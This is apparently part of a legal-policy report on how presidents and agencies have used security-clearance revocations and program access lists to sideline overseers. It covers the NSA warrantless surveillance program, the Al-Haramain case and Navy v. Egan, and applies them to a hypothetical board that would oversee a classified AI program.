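On August 15, 2018, Trump announced through his press secretary that he was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director and a harsh critic of his. The statement accused Brennan of erratic conduct and wild outbursts. Trump then told *The Wall Street Journal* that the decision was connected to the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the White House had never done the paperwork to revoke the clearance. But Brennan wrote in his 2020 memoir that the CIA had refused to let him consult his own classified records because of Trump's directive.

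Trump's second administration has revoked clearances on a larger scale and followed through more consistently. The table lists the main revocations, excluding those in his orders against law firms.

| Date | People affected | How it happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 49 former intelligence officials who signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, and former national security adviser John Bolton | Executive order | Using intelligence credentials for politics; for Bolton, sensitive material in his memoir |
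| January 2025 | Mark Milley, retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Decision by Defense Secretary Hegseth | Undermining the chain of command |
| March 22, 2025 | 15 named people, including Joe Biden, and the rest of Biden's family | Presidential memorandum | Access "no longer in the national interest" |
| April 9, 2025 | Chris Krebs, former head of the government's cybersecurity agency | Presidential memorandum | Abuse of his government authority |
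| August 19, 2025 | 37 current and former national security officials | Announcement on X by the director of national intelligence | Politicizing intelligence and failing to safeguard it |
| August 7, 2026 | Frank Kendall, former Air Force secretary | Pentagon decision | Disclosing sensitive information about Air Force One to the media |

Agencies usually investigate a concern and then decide whether to revoke a clearance, but the March memorandum began with the president's decision and directed every agency head to revoke any active clearances and "immediately rescind" access. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), in a lawsuit by the national security lawyer Mark Zaid, one of the fifteen. The director of national intelligence announced Zaid's revocation on social media before the president signed the memorandum.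 Over the following days and weeks, agencies wrote to tell Zaid that they had carried it out.

Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades. The government acknowledged in court that the agencies had given him none of their usual process. No adjudicator assessed him under the thirteen guidelines, and he had no chance to reply to a statement of reasons or to appeal. The memorandum referred only to the "national interest", and the court noted that it did not mention national security, the standard in Executive Order 12968.

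The 37 people on the August 2025 list seem to have had no more warning. One of them, Harry Hannah, had worked in the intelligence community for 41 years and learned of the decision from a friend's email. In *Purged by Tweet* (2026), The Steady State and Hannah describe a revocation with no interview, specific allegation or explanation. A year later he still did not know what he had supposedly done. He believes the purpose was to frighten people still serving.

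Kendall at least faced a specific accusation, that he gave classified information to a news outlet, though the Pentagon's spokesman would not say which one. ABC News' *Pentagon revokes former Air Force secretary's access to classified information* (2026) connects the accusation to his comments in *The New York Times* that there was not enough time to make all the normal modifications to the jet Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing any classified information, and three days later he said he would sue, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

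Most of the people in the table had already left government. They lost briefings, consulting work or a mark of status, but they were not in charge of inspecting anything. Some people on the August 2025 list were still in office, which makes their position closer to that of the model board's members. The Krebs memorandum also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the company where Krebs worked, pending a review. A president could use the same method to suspend the clearances of a board member's staff.

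### The government's case for speed and discretion

There are good reasons to let officials act quickly and without a detailed explanation. Someone who has begun leaking can copy more files during a notice period, and the government can't recover a secret once a rival has it. The explanation might reveal how officials learned of the problem, for instance through an informant or a wiretap.

The case for discretion is that a clearance involves a prediction about how someone will behave. Officials can reasonably doubt someone's future conduct without proving past wrongdoing, and the government's standard requires them to act on that doubt. Agencies also get their authority over clearances from the president, who answers to voters for how they use it. On this view, rules that one president wrote to manage the executive branch should not prevent a later one from making a decision himself. The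 government argued in Zaid's case that the March memorandum should itself count as an individual national security assessment.

The argument from speed is strong, but it mostly supports suspension. An agency can cut off access the same day and accept a written reply afterward, and the executive orders already let it leave classified details out of its reasons. To skip the reply, the government has to rely on discretion. That is easier to defend for a retired official, who may have no current need for access, than for a board member whose statutory job is to inspect a program. It is also easier to defend for one person than for a list. The March memorandum gave the same reason for fifteen people and for unnamed relatives of Biden, so it is hard to read as a separate prediction about each person.

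## Refusing access to a single program: the NSA surveillance case, 2001–2007

An official can keep an overseer out of one program without revoking her clearance by leaving her name off the program's access list. He doesn't have to accuse her of anything, and she has no right to appeal. Leaving her off the list is also less likely to make the news than revoking her clearance.

The best-documented example is the President's Surveillance Program. President George W. Bush first authorized it on October 4, 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and renewed it about every 45 days until early 2007. The NSA intercepted calls and emails into and out of the United States when it believed one party was linked to al-Qaeda. It also collected records of telephone and internet contacts in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires an order from a special court for surveillance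 inside the country, but the program operated without one. *The New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005.

Congress later ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. They published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) and sent Congress a longer classified version, which the government has since released with deletions.

### Who controlled the list

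Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel when the program began and became attorney general in 2005, told the inspectors general that the president personally decided every request to give access to someone who was not helping to run it, including officials at the Justice Department. According to the formerly classified volume by the Offices of Inspectors General (2009), NSA director Michael Hayden could approve operational staff from the NSA, FBI and CIA, and he later delegated that power to the program's manager. But he needed White House approval to give access to people who could check the program's work, namely members of Congress, judges of the surveillance court and the NSA's own inspector general.

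The table shows how long some of the people with a role in checking the program waited for access to it.

| Person or group | When they gained access | Time since the program began |
|---|---|---|
| Presiding judge of the surveillance court | January 31, 2002 | Almost 4 months |
| NSA inspector general | August 2002 | About 10 months |
| Deputy attorney general | Early 2004, after the White House turned down an earlier deputy | More than 2 years |
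| Justice Department terrorism prosecutors | Mid-2004 | More than 2½ years |
| The surveillance court's other judges | January 2006 | More than 4 years |

The White House wanted only a few people to have access to the program, and the people who faced these delays were not among them. Neither report attributes the delays to doubts about anyone's loyalty or eligibility for a clearance.

Each renewal of the program relied on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who wrote the first of these memoranda also had no access to the program and did not know what their work was for.

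### One lawyer and his supervisor

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the president and attorney general on whether proposed actions are legal. From October 2001 until he left in May 2003, John Yoo, a deputy in the office, was the only person there with access to the program. Jay Bybee, the Senate-confirmed head of the office and Yoo's supervisor from November 2001 to March 2003, never gained access. Bybee told the inspectors general that he learned of Yoo's work on the program from the press. He also said that the head of the office must know about every opinion it issues.

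The office normally has other lawyers review its opinions before it sends them out, but no one there could review Yoo's. Only two Justice Department officials outside the office and the FBI had access in those years: Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, who ran the department's dealings with the surveillance court. Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. He later asked for access for his deputy and his chief of staff, but the White House did not grant it. Neither Ashcroft nor Yoo gave an interview for the review, so it could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for that access or how Yoo got the assignment.

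Yoo's main opinion, from November 2001, concluded that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security. Lawyers who read it later found serious problems. Yoo did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for fifteen days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a leading Supreme Court case on the limits of presidential power, and described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

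Other lawyers found the problems once they could read the file. When Yoo left, the White House chose Patrick Philbin to take over his role in the program. By August 2003, about three months later, Philbin was raising concerns with Ashcroft. Philbin then persuaded the vice president's counsel to give access to Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, who agreed that parts of the program lacked legal support. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, also agreed after his own briefing.

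In March 2004 Ashcroft fell seriously ill. Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify the next renewal. Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask for his signature, and Ashcroft told them that Comey was now in charge. Bush renewed the program on March 11, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller each drafted a letter of resignation. On March 17 Bush decided to change some of the program's activities and end others.

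The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to have relied on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment. He concluded that the White House's control of the access list had undermined the department's ability to do its legal job in the program's early phase. The events of 2003 and 2004 support him. The program had run for almost two years on Yoo's opinions before a second reviewer, Philbin, was given access. Philbin began to raise doubts within months, even though the White House had picked him itself. Allowing only one reviewer at first had delayed that criticism.

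### The surveillance court, inspectors and Congress

The presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of the program in January 2002 at a briefing where Ashcroft stressed that no one was asking the court to approve it. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had a similar briefing that May and asked how far the president's authority went. The Justice Department answered in a letter signed by Yoo. She was allowed to read it at the White House but not to keep it, and according to her it gave a broad overview of the legal theory without analyzing the program. She was not allowed to discuss any of this with the other judges on her court until January 2006.

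The program was relevant to those judges' work because the NSA was passing leads to the FBI, and some of the resulting information ended up in applications for ordinary surveillance orders. Baker, who represented the government before the court, got access only after he found "strange, unattributed" language that pointed to something he had not been told about. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the delay in bringing in Baker's office and the court had put the department's relationship with the court at risk, and that clearing so few lawyers and judges had created avoidable workload problems.

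The NSA's own inspector general also had to wait to be briefed. According to the agency's general counsel at the time, the president would not allow it before August 2002. Hayden did not remember why, but he thought it would have been inappropriate to bring in the inspector general before operations had stabilized, and he recalled having to "make a case" to the White House when he wanted to brief him. Until the inspector general was briefed, one of the agency's lawyers did most of the oversight.

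Once the inspector general had access, his office carried out three investigations and ten reviews of the agency's controls. In 2005 it compared the telephone numbers and internet addresses approved for interception with those the NSA was actually intercepting. The lists did not match because the NSA had failed to drop some targets and had added others through typing errors. The office found no intentional misuse. It could make that finding and discover the errors only because it could see the records.

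Oversight staff at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), created in 2005, also did not get access to the program in time. ODNI's inspector general concluded that this limited what the agency's oversight offices could do.

Congress did receive some information about the program. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and their staff between October 25, 2001 and January 17, 2007, 17 of them before the press disclosures of December 2005. That is roughly one every three months before the disclosures and more than two a month afterward. Hayden said that no member had ever suggested stopping the program. Gonzales told the Senate that congressional leaders at a March 2004 briefing had agreed it should continue, but three of those present disputed his account, including Nancy Pelosi, who said she had made her disagreement clear.

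### The blocked ethics inquiry

The court, the inspectors and Congress all eventually got at least some access, but the Office of Professional Responsibility, the Justice Department's ethics office for its lawyers, was refused outright. On January 9, 2006, Representative Maurice Hinchey and three other House Democrats asked it to investigate the department's role in approving the program. The head of the office, H. Marshall Jarrett, opened an inquiry and began requesting the necessary clearances that month. On May 9 he learned that the clearances had been denied, and the next day he told Hinchey that he had closed the case.

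At first, officials would not say who had denied the clearances. When a reporter asked whether Jarrett had come to him for help, Gonzales declined to discuss it. Spokesmen for the NSA and the director of national intelligence referred questions back to Gonzales's public remarks, according to Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program*. At a hearing on July 18, Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked Gonzales about the denial. Gonzales testified that the president had made the decision, as he did on access for everyone without an operational role.

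Jarrett's internal memos, which the department gave to Congress at about the same time, show what happened to other requests. *Gonzales*, a CBS News story by Hendin and Lambidakis, describes his complaints to the deputy attorney general in February, March and April that he was "unable to move forward". He wanted access for himself and six of his staff. Meanwhile, "a large team of attorneys and agents" had quickly received clearances to find out who had leaked the program to the *Times*. Some of the department's civil lawyers, who would defend the program in court, also had clearances.

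Jarrett added that the five private citizens on the new Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had received clearances and a briefing. He seems to have been wrong about the briefing, or to have meant a lesser one. Solomon (2006), in *Oversight Board Briefed on NSA Spy Program*, reported for the Associated Press that the board did not get its "long-awaited" briefing from the NSA until November 2006. The board, which Congress later rebuilt as an independent agency, was still briefed a year before Jarrett's lawyers could start work.

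The refusal was probably a decision about this one program, though people at the time generally described it as a denial of "security clearances". Jarrett wrote that his office had handled cases involving information "classified at the highest levels", and that no one had stopped any of its investigations since it was created in 1975. Gonzales also spoke of "access to the program". The dissenting members of the House Judiciary Committee complained that they could not tell whether the lawyers lacked the right level of clearance or had it but still could not see this information. Outsiders often can't tell which is the case, which makes this kind of refusal harder to challenge.

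### The government's reasons

The White House said that a program this secret required limiting how many people knew about it. This is a serious argument, because every added reader could leak the program, and someone had just leaked it to a newspaper. But Jarrett was asking to add seven people to a list that had recently grown by a large team. Two senior officials also told Government Executive that he wanted only papers the Justice Department already held, such as legal opinions and internal messages, and not other agencies' secrets. Letting seven government lawyers read their own department's papers would have added a little risk.

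In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Department of Justice Oversight* (2007), Specter said that clearing so many other lawyers raised the obvious question of whether the administration had an interest in avoiding the ethics office's opinion. The White House may well have reasoned that the leak investigators and civil lawyers had a stronger need-to-know than the ethics office because they were protecting the secret and the program, respectively. But that standard would limit access to people protecting the program and so exclude its critics.

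The secrecy also made the program less useful. CIA officers told the inspectors general that too few working-level staff had access for the agency to make full use of what the NSA collected, because a disproportionate share of the people first given access were senior managers.

The White House's second reason was that the program already received proper legal review every 45 days, with the attorney general involved. But the Justice Department lawyers who conducted that review were the people whose conduct Jarrett was supposed to examine. For the program's first year and a half, the review had also depended on one man's opinions. In Sensenbrenner's *Requesting the President and Directing the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General* (2006), the House Judiciary Committee's majority pointed to another reviewer, the NSA's inspector general. His office mainly checked whether the NSA was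 following the president's authorizations, and was not examining whether Justice Department lawyers had met professional standards when they called those authorizations legal.

The majority argued mainly that Jarrett's office investigates misconduct by lawyers and should not rule on whether a Defense Department program is constitutional. They were partly right, since Hinchey had asked whether the surveillance was permissible under existing law, and Government Executive reported that the inquiry set out to answer that. An ethics office is an odd place to settle such a question. But the majority's own report quotes a description of the office's jurisdiction that includes lawyers' exercise of their authority to "provide legal advice". The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, had already declined to investigate the legal advice because he thought it belonged to Jarrett's office,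 and had sent a congresswoman's request there. The majority's objection would have justified narrowing the inquiry, but not refusing access altogether.

Gonzales also had a personal stake in the outcome. HuffPost cites a *National Journal* report that he kept advising Bush on whether to let the inquiry proceed after learning that it would focus on his conduct. It adds that the inquiry closed shortly after Jarrett told his superiors that he wanted to interview two senior lawyers who had clashed with Gonzales over the program. This doesn't prove that Gonzales or Bush acted to protect him, but the access rules contained no safeguard against their doing so. They left the decision to the president and did not require him to exclude an adviser with a personal stake.

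### The reversal

Fine later opened his own inquiry into the department's use of the program. He asked the White House for additional clearances on October 20, 2006, and got them in November, after elections that gave Democrats control of Congress, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Media Matters' *AP article on new DOJ probe of domestic spying program failed to note that Bush blocked previous one* (2006). Hinchey questioned the timing. The elections may not fully explain why Fine got the clearances, because the inspector general's office, unlike Jarrett's, had a statutory right of access to the department's records.

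Jarrett's lawyers waited another year. On November 13, 2007, four days after Michael Mukasey took office as attorney general, Justice Department officials said that Bush had approved their clearances. The *Times* story, excerpted in *White House Allows Clearances In NSA Investigation*, presented this as a sign that Mukasey wanted to correct what many in Congress saw as an improper decision. Another part of the story, in Infowarrior's *Bush Allows Clearances for N.S.A. Inquiry*, suggests that the clearance issue had been resolved before the Senate confirmed him, although Democrats gave him the credit. Members of Congress had been protesting, and the White House had needed the Senate's votes for a new attorney general. The available accounts do not establish which of these factors mattered most.

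By then, 22 months had passed since Jarrett's first request. The last presidential authorization had expired in February 2007, and the surveillance court was supervising the activities that continued. Yoo, Ashcroft and Gonzales had all left the department. The inspectors general noted in July 2009 that the ethics office still had not finished its review. The refusal had delayed the inquiry long enough to keep it from affecting the program.

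### Cleared lawyers in the Al-Haramain case

The ethics office's case leaves some doubt about which permission its lawyers lacked. In a lawsuit over the same program, the answer is clear because the government agreed in court that two lawyers were eligible for Top Secret information but still refused to show it to them.

The plaintiffs were the Oregon branch of the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity the government had designated as a terrorist organization, and two American citizens associated with it. During the designation proceedings, officials had accidentally given the charity a classified document. The plaintiffs sued in February 2006, alleging that the government had intercepted their communications without a warrant in 2004. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the document was a state secret and that the plaintiffs could not pursue their claims without it. But the court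 sent the case back for a ruling on whether FISA, which lets people sue over illegal surveillance, overrides the state secrets privilege.

Judge Vaughn Walker ruled that it does. In January 2009 he ordered the government to process clearances for the plaintiffs' lawyers so that both sides could see the evidence on which he would decide. The government did so and found two of the lawyers suitable for access to Top Secret and compartmented information. The NSA's director then determined that they had no need-to-know.

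The Justice Department's *Government Defendants' Response to Court Orders* (2009) argued that eligibility did not entitle the lawyers to see anything without a need-to-know. It added that they would also have had to be read in, and that this briefing would itself have revealed classified information. The director's reasons for his decision were that helping private parties with a private lawsuit was not a "governmental function" and that disclosure would cause exceptional harm to national security. The filing relied on *Navy v. Egan* to argue that no court could review his judgment.

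In a May 22 order in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2009), Walker objected that officials were refusing to cooperate because they claimed the lawyers did not need information "that the court has determined they do need to know". He told the government to explain why he should not punish it by treating its liability as established.

In its *Government Defendants' Response to Court's Order to Show Cause* (2009), the Justice Department argued that it had not disobeyed any order, because Walker had never ordered it to hand over the document. If he did, it wanted the chance to appeal before complying. At a hearing on June 3, Walker put off deciding on sanctions and told the plaintiffs to seek judgment without a trial, according to emptywheel's blog post *The al-Haramain Order from Walker* (2009), which reproduces the result. He ruled for them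 in 2010 on public evidence, but the appeals court threw out the damages award in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed such claims against the government.

The director's first reason would be much weaker against the model board, since a member inspecting a program under a statute is, by any normal reading, performing a governmental function. His second reason would apply to a board member as easily as to a private lawyer, because it depends on the information, not on who requests access.

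The plaintiffs also argued that Walker was an "authorized holder" of the document, because it was in the court's files, and could therefore decide who else needed to see it. The government replied that lawfully holding classified information does not give someone the authority to share it, and that the agency that originated it has the final say. If that is right, a board member with access to an AI program could not share information about it with an engineer on the board's staff without the agency's approval, even if the engineer had the same clearance.

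### Selective access to an AI program

Suppose the agency in the worked example reads the model board's chair into its cyber program but none of the engineers. She goes to a government office, reads a summary of the model's test results and leaves without a copy, much as Kollar-Kotelly did with Yoo's letter. The agency can then truthfully say that it has briefed the board. But judging by what Yoo's successors found, the mistakes will probably be in details that the summary omits, and she will have no one to check them with. Selective access could be more useful to the agency than a flat refusal, because it gives the program the appearance of oversight.

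Protection against removal would not help her, because she could be denied access without any threat to her job. The surveillance court's judges have life tenure on the federal bench, which is stronger than the for-cause protection of the board's members, yet for over four years at most one of them at a time had access to the program.

Delay would matter more for AI than it did for surveillance. A large training run can take a few months. The NSA's inspector general waited about ten months for access, and an AI overseer who waited that long might arrive when the model was already in use. But the model board's statute requires its approval before a run starts, so an agency that stalled would delay its own program, unless the president went ahead without the board. Bush did something close to that on March 11, 2004, when he asserted in an authorization that his powers as commander in chief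 displaced any law to the contrary, including FISA.

Political pressure eventually widened access to the program, but nearly all of that pressure came after the *Times* story in December 2005. The other surveillance judges gained access the following month, and briefings to Congress multiplied. Because the program's existence was already public, Jarrett could tell Hinchey in an ordinary letter that he had been refused access, and Hinchey could make a public issue of it. If the existence of an AI program were classified, the board might not even be able to say publicly that the agency had refused it access.

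## What the Supreme Court decided in Navy v. Egan

*Navy v. Egan* was about a laborer at a submarine base. The government relied on it in the Al-Haramain case to keep cleared lawyers from seeing a document, and officials also cite it when they claim that the president alone controls clearances. How well it supports an argument against the model board depends on how far the Supreme Court was interpreting the Constitution rather than a civil service statute.

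### The laborer and his clearance

The Navy hired Thomas Egan in November 1981 to work at its refit base in Bremerton, Washington, which serviced Trident nuclear submarines. Every job there required a security clearance, but Egan started before the Navy had decided whether to give him one. The Navy kept him off the submarines while it investigated him. He became a laborer leader the following April.

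In February 1983 the Navy told Egan it intended to deny the clearance. It cited his convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier firearms convictions he had left off his job application, and his own account of past drinking problems. Egan replied through his union that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to cover convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. His supervisors spoke well of him. The Navy denied the clearance in May. It dismissed him in July because the base had no job he could do without a clearance.

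The Navy had taken fifteen months to investigate Egan. By then he had worked long enough to gain the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals. Congress had given agencies two ways to dismiss someone they considered a security risk, and only one allowed an appeal to the MSPB.

| | Removal for cause (section 7513) | Removal for national security (section 7532) |
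|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Agency officials | The head of the agency |
| Pay before removal | Egan's continued | The agency head can stop it at once |
| Hearing | Before the MSPB | Before a panel inside the agency |
| Outside review | The MSPB, then a federal appeals court | None by the MSPB, and none by any court in the government's view |

The Navy dismissed Egan for cause. An MSPB official heard his appeal and ruled for him in December 1983. She wanted proof that he had done what the Navy alleged and that his conduct could harm national security, but the Navy had submitted little beyond its own letters and arguments.

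The full MSPB overruled her in 1985, treating the case as a test for many similar appeals. It decided that it could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether Egan had received notice, reasons and a chance to respond, but that it would not review whether the Navy's reasons were good.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. Judge Pauline Newman (1986), in *Thomas E. Egan, Petitioner, v. Department of the Navy, Respondent*, pointed out that Congress had exempted national security removals from MSPB review and that the Navy had chosen not to use that procedure. She presumed that full review applied unless Congress had ruled it out, and added that a president cannot cancel an act of Congress by executive order. In a footnote, she noted an outside brief's warning that agencies could deny clearances to get around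 employees' legal protections.

Chief Judge Howard Markey dissented. He wrote that Egan disputed the Navy's judgment about the facts but not the facts themselves. Markey considered protecting secrets part of the president's constitutional responsibility for national defense. He was also alarmed that MSPB officials had ordered the Navy to grant clearances in other cases.

### The majority's reasoning

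The Supreme Court reversed the Federal Circuit on February 23, 1988, by five votes to three, with Justice Anthony Kennedy taking no part. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), written for the majority by Justice Harry Blackmun, addressed what it called the "narrow" question of whether a statute gave the MSPB authority to review the substance of a clearance decision while reviewing a dismissal. The Court held that it did not.

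After setting out the two dismissal procedures, Blackmun wrote that the president, as commander in chief, may classify national security information, control access to it and decide who is trustworthy enough for an executive branch job that involves it. He said this authority comes "primarily" from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Blackmun was willing to accept the Federal Circuit's presumption in favor of review as a general rule, but not for national security.

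He wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, because an official must first find that granting it is clearly consistent with national security. He described that finding as a prediction of whether someone might reveal secrets, perhaps under pressure. A person who had done nothing wrong could be denied a clearance because close relatives live in a hostile country.

Blackmun thought that only people with expertise in protecting classified information could make such predictions, and that an "outside nonexpert body" could not reasonably review them or decide how much risk was acceptable. He quoted an earlier case to support the view that an agency head responsible for keeping secrets should have the final say on whom to trust with them.

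Blackmun then returned to the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. It let the MSPB review removals, suspensions of more than 14 days, cuts in grade or pay, and short furloughs, but did not list clearance denials. The MSPB's predecessor had apparently never reviewed clearance decisions, and he found no sign that Congress wanted to change that.

The standards of proof also conflicted. At the MSPB, an agency had to show that its case was more likely right than wrong, whereas security officials had to resolve doubts against the employee. If the Navy thought there was a one-in-three chance that a worker had sold secrets, it would have to deny him a clearance, and it could then lose the appeal because he probably hadn't sold any. This is the majority's best statutory argument, because it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that result.

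### What the MSPB could still review

After *Egan*, the MSPB could still decide whether there was cause for a dismissal, whether the agency had actually denied the clearance, and whether it could have moved the employee to a job that didn't require one. It could also enforce the procedures in the dismissal statute. The government also accepted some review of the clearance process. In the Supreme Court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1987), Deputy Solicitor General Louis Cohen explained the MSPB's view that a clearance decision made without proper procedures was invalid and so gave no cause for removal.

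Egan got this limited review because the Navy dismissed him, and without a dismissal or a similar penalty there would have been none. Cohen noted that the MSPB could do nothing for an employee who kept his job but could not enter part of a base because he had no clearance, since there was "nothing for the Board's jurisdiction to attach to". An engineer on the model board's staff would be in the same position if an agency ended her access but she kept her post and salary.

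### Justice White's dissent

Justice Byron White, dissenting with Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, agreed that the government had a compelling interest in protecting secrets, but he saw no need to rewrite the civil service laws to protect them. If an agency did not trust the MSPB with a case, it could use the national security procedure, which excluded the MSPB but gave the employee a hearing inside the agency. White inferred that Congress meant every dismissed employee to have a hearing on the reasons, either before the MSPB or inside the agency, whereas the majority's rule allowed the Navy to avoid both.

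White also relied on *Greene v. McElroy*, in which the Court had refused to infer from official silence that anyone had authorized a clearance procedure that didn't allow people to confront witnesses. He argued that the *Egan* majority was drawing that kind of inference from Congress's silence. The majority had stressed that nothing in the 1978 Act directed the MSPB to go further, and White replied that nothing in the Act prohibited it from doing so.

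Justice White doubted that review by the Merit Systems Protection Board would endanger secrets. Egan's case seemed to involve no sensitive information, and the board could read classified documents in private, as courts do. White expected the board to defer to the agency even under the ordinary standard of proof.

Blackmun answered that the national security procedure was harsher. Under it, an agency could suspend the employee without pay, tell him less about the reasons and then bar him from working there again. He also noted that Egan had received written reasons, a chance to respond and an appeal within the Navy.

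White was right that Egan lost something important. No one outside the Navy, and no hearing officer inside it, had to decide whether its reasons justified denying him a clearance. But White disagreed with the majority about what Congress had provided, and didn't discuss whether the Constitution would have prevented Congress from ordering full review.

### The broad reading

On the broad reading of *Egan*, the Constitution gives the president control over clearances and access, and courts may not intervene. Some executive branch lawyers go further and argue that Congress can't interfere either. Their reading would be more useful to a president who wanted to exclude the model board, because the board's power to inspect would come from Congress.

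Within months of the decision, the Justice Department's *Brief for the Appellees* (1988), filed in another Supreme Court case about classified information, argued that the Constitution gives the president complete authority over national defense and foreign affairs within the executive branch. In 2003 a department official cited *Egan* for the president's "exclusive power" to decide on clearances. Four years later Attorney General Michael Mukasey cited the decision in a letter to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, writing that national security information was subject to the president's constitutional control.

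The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017) quotes President Trump as asserting, in similar language, that his authority over such information "flows from the Constitution" and doesn't depend on a grant from Congress. The quoted phrase closely follows Blackmun's wording.

The department has also applied its view of presidential power to oversight legislation. It told Congress that one bill on disclosing classified information violated the separation of powers. It accepted another bill that let an agency head withhold an inspector general's report from the intelligence committees, as long as the committees were told why. On that view, a law that helps overseers get information is acceptable only if the executive branch can still refuse to provide it.

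### Fisher's narrow reading

In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, Louis Fisher (2009), a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, argued that officials and judges had read far too much into the case. He reviewed more than 180 court decisions that cited it. In his view, *Egan* decided only what one statute allowed one agency to review, and the passages about presidential power were digressions.

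The government's own filings are good evidence for Fisher's reading. In the Justice Department's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1987), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the question was whether the MSPB "is authorized by statute" to review the substance of a clearance decision. According to Fisher, the department's main brief described the case as one of "statutory construction" that depended on what Congress intended.

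In the same brief, the government's lawyers wrote that courts were reluctant to intrude on military and national security matters "absent an unambiguous grant of jurisdiction by Congress". Blackmun used nearly the same sentence but changed the exception to "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher sees this as proof that the president's power depends on what Congress enacts. He reads the phrase about authority existing apart from any congressional grant to mean that a president may act when Congress has been silent, but may not violate a statute.

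Fisher also found in Blackmun's papers a one-page summary of the case written on the day of the decision. In the lines Fisher quotes, Blackmun described the holding in terms of the MSPB's authority "under the statute utilized" and did not mention the president's constitutional power.

The oral argument also supports the narrow reading. When a justice suggested that the statute's wording did not require the government's interpretation, Cohen agreed. He relied instead on the nature of clearance decisions and how agencies had historically made them. Egan's lawyer, William Nold, complained that the government had built a "cloud" called national security around the statute until no one could see it.

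One justice compared the case with the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. The Court had once refused to examine whether officials had classified a record properly, and Congress responded by changing the law so that judges would. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (1987) had noted that this change followed a vigorous debate and passed over a president's veto. It argued that Congress would hardly have opened clearances to review "without saying so and without debate". This argument assumes that Congress might have allowed review by saying so, although the government did not concede that such a law would be constitutional.

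Fisher adds that no one in the case represented Congress. The Justice Department defended the president's power, and Nold, who was trying to get a laborer his job back, had little reason to defend the power of Congress. The Court could therefore include broad statements about the executive in its opinion without much challenge.

### How far the text supports each reading

The narrow reading better describes what the Court held. Blackmun answered a question about a statute, and nothing in the holding prevents Congress from writing a different statute. But Fisher goes too far when he treats the constitutional passages as a digression. Blackmun discussed the president's power before he examined what the 1978 Act let the MSPB review, and he wrote that the Act left the majority "fortified in our conclusion", which implies that he had already reached one. Much of his reasoning about prediction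 and expertise also closely followed the government's petition, including the point about an "outside, inexpert body".

A central phrase in the opinion is ambiguous. Blackmun wrote that the decision to grant a clearance is "committed by law" to the executive agency concerned. Fisher asks whether "law" meant a statute or the Constitution, and observes that Blackmun seemed at first to mean the Constitution, which would support the broad reading. But the word "primarily" in the next paragraph suggests that the Constitution was not the only source of the president's authority.

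Fisher may also put too much weight on the exception for cases in which Congress has "specifically" provided otherwise, a phrase he often quotes. Blackmun was describing when courts defer to the executive, so a statute that required judges to review clearance decisions would easily fit the exception. Ordering the NSA by statute to admit a board member to a program would also raise the question of whether Congress can decide who gets access, which the parties in *Egan* never argued.

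The broad reading has a similar gap. The president can control access without a statute, but that does not show that he can defy one. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* concludes that courts have not precisely settled how much independent power the president has over access, and that he and Congress appear largely to share control of it. Fisher found that lower courts were divided. Some quoted Blackmun's exception for Congress, and others left it out.

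### Questions that Egan left open

The Navy had hired Egan to do its own work, not to oversee it, and this mattered to the argument that the courts could trust the Navy. In their reply brief, the government's lawyers wrote that agencies had a strong incentive to avoid mistakes because replacing an experienced employee was expensive. Markey had found it ridiculous to imagine the Navy hiring Egan and then scheming to deny itself his services. An intelligence agency would not have that incentive to keep the model board's inspectors, because it didn't hire them and might be glad to lose them.

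The Senate also had not confirmed Egan, as it would confirm a member of the model board. The Court did not say in *Egan* whether an agency may find a confirmed official too risky to do the job. The government could still quote Blackmun's reference to any "position in the Executive Branch" that gives access to secrets. If the board belongs to the executive branch, those words cover its members.

Congress had also created the MSPB as an independent body, so that status would do little to help the model board under Egan. But the MSPB wanted to judge someone else's clearance, while the model board would want access to a program. The model board's engineers might understand a training run better than anyone in the agency's security office, but that would not answer Blackmun's objection, which concerned expertise in protecting secrets.

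No statute entitled Egan to see classified information, and the 1978 Act didn't address clearances. The model board's statute would expressly let the board inspect classified programs, which is much closer to Congress having "specifically" provided otherwise. A court could still hold that the right to inspect doesn't include a right to a clearance.

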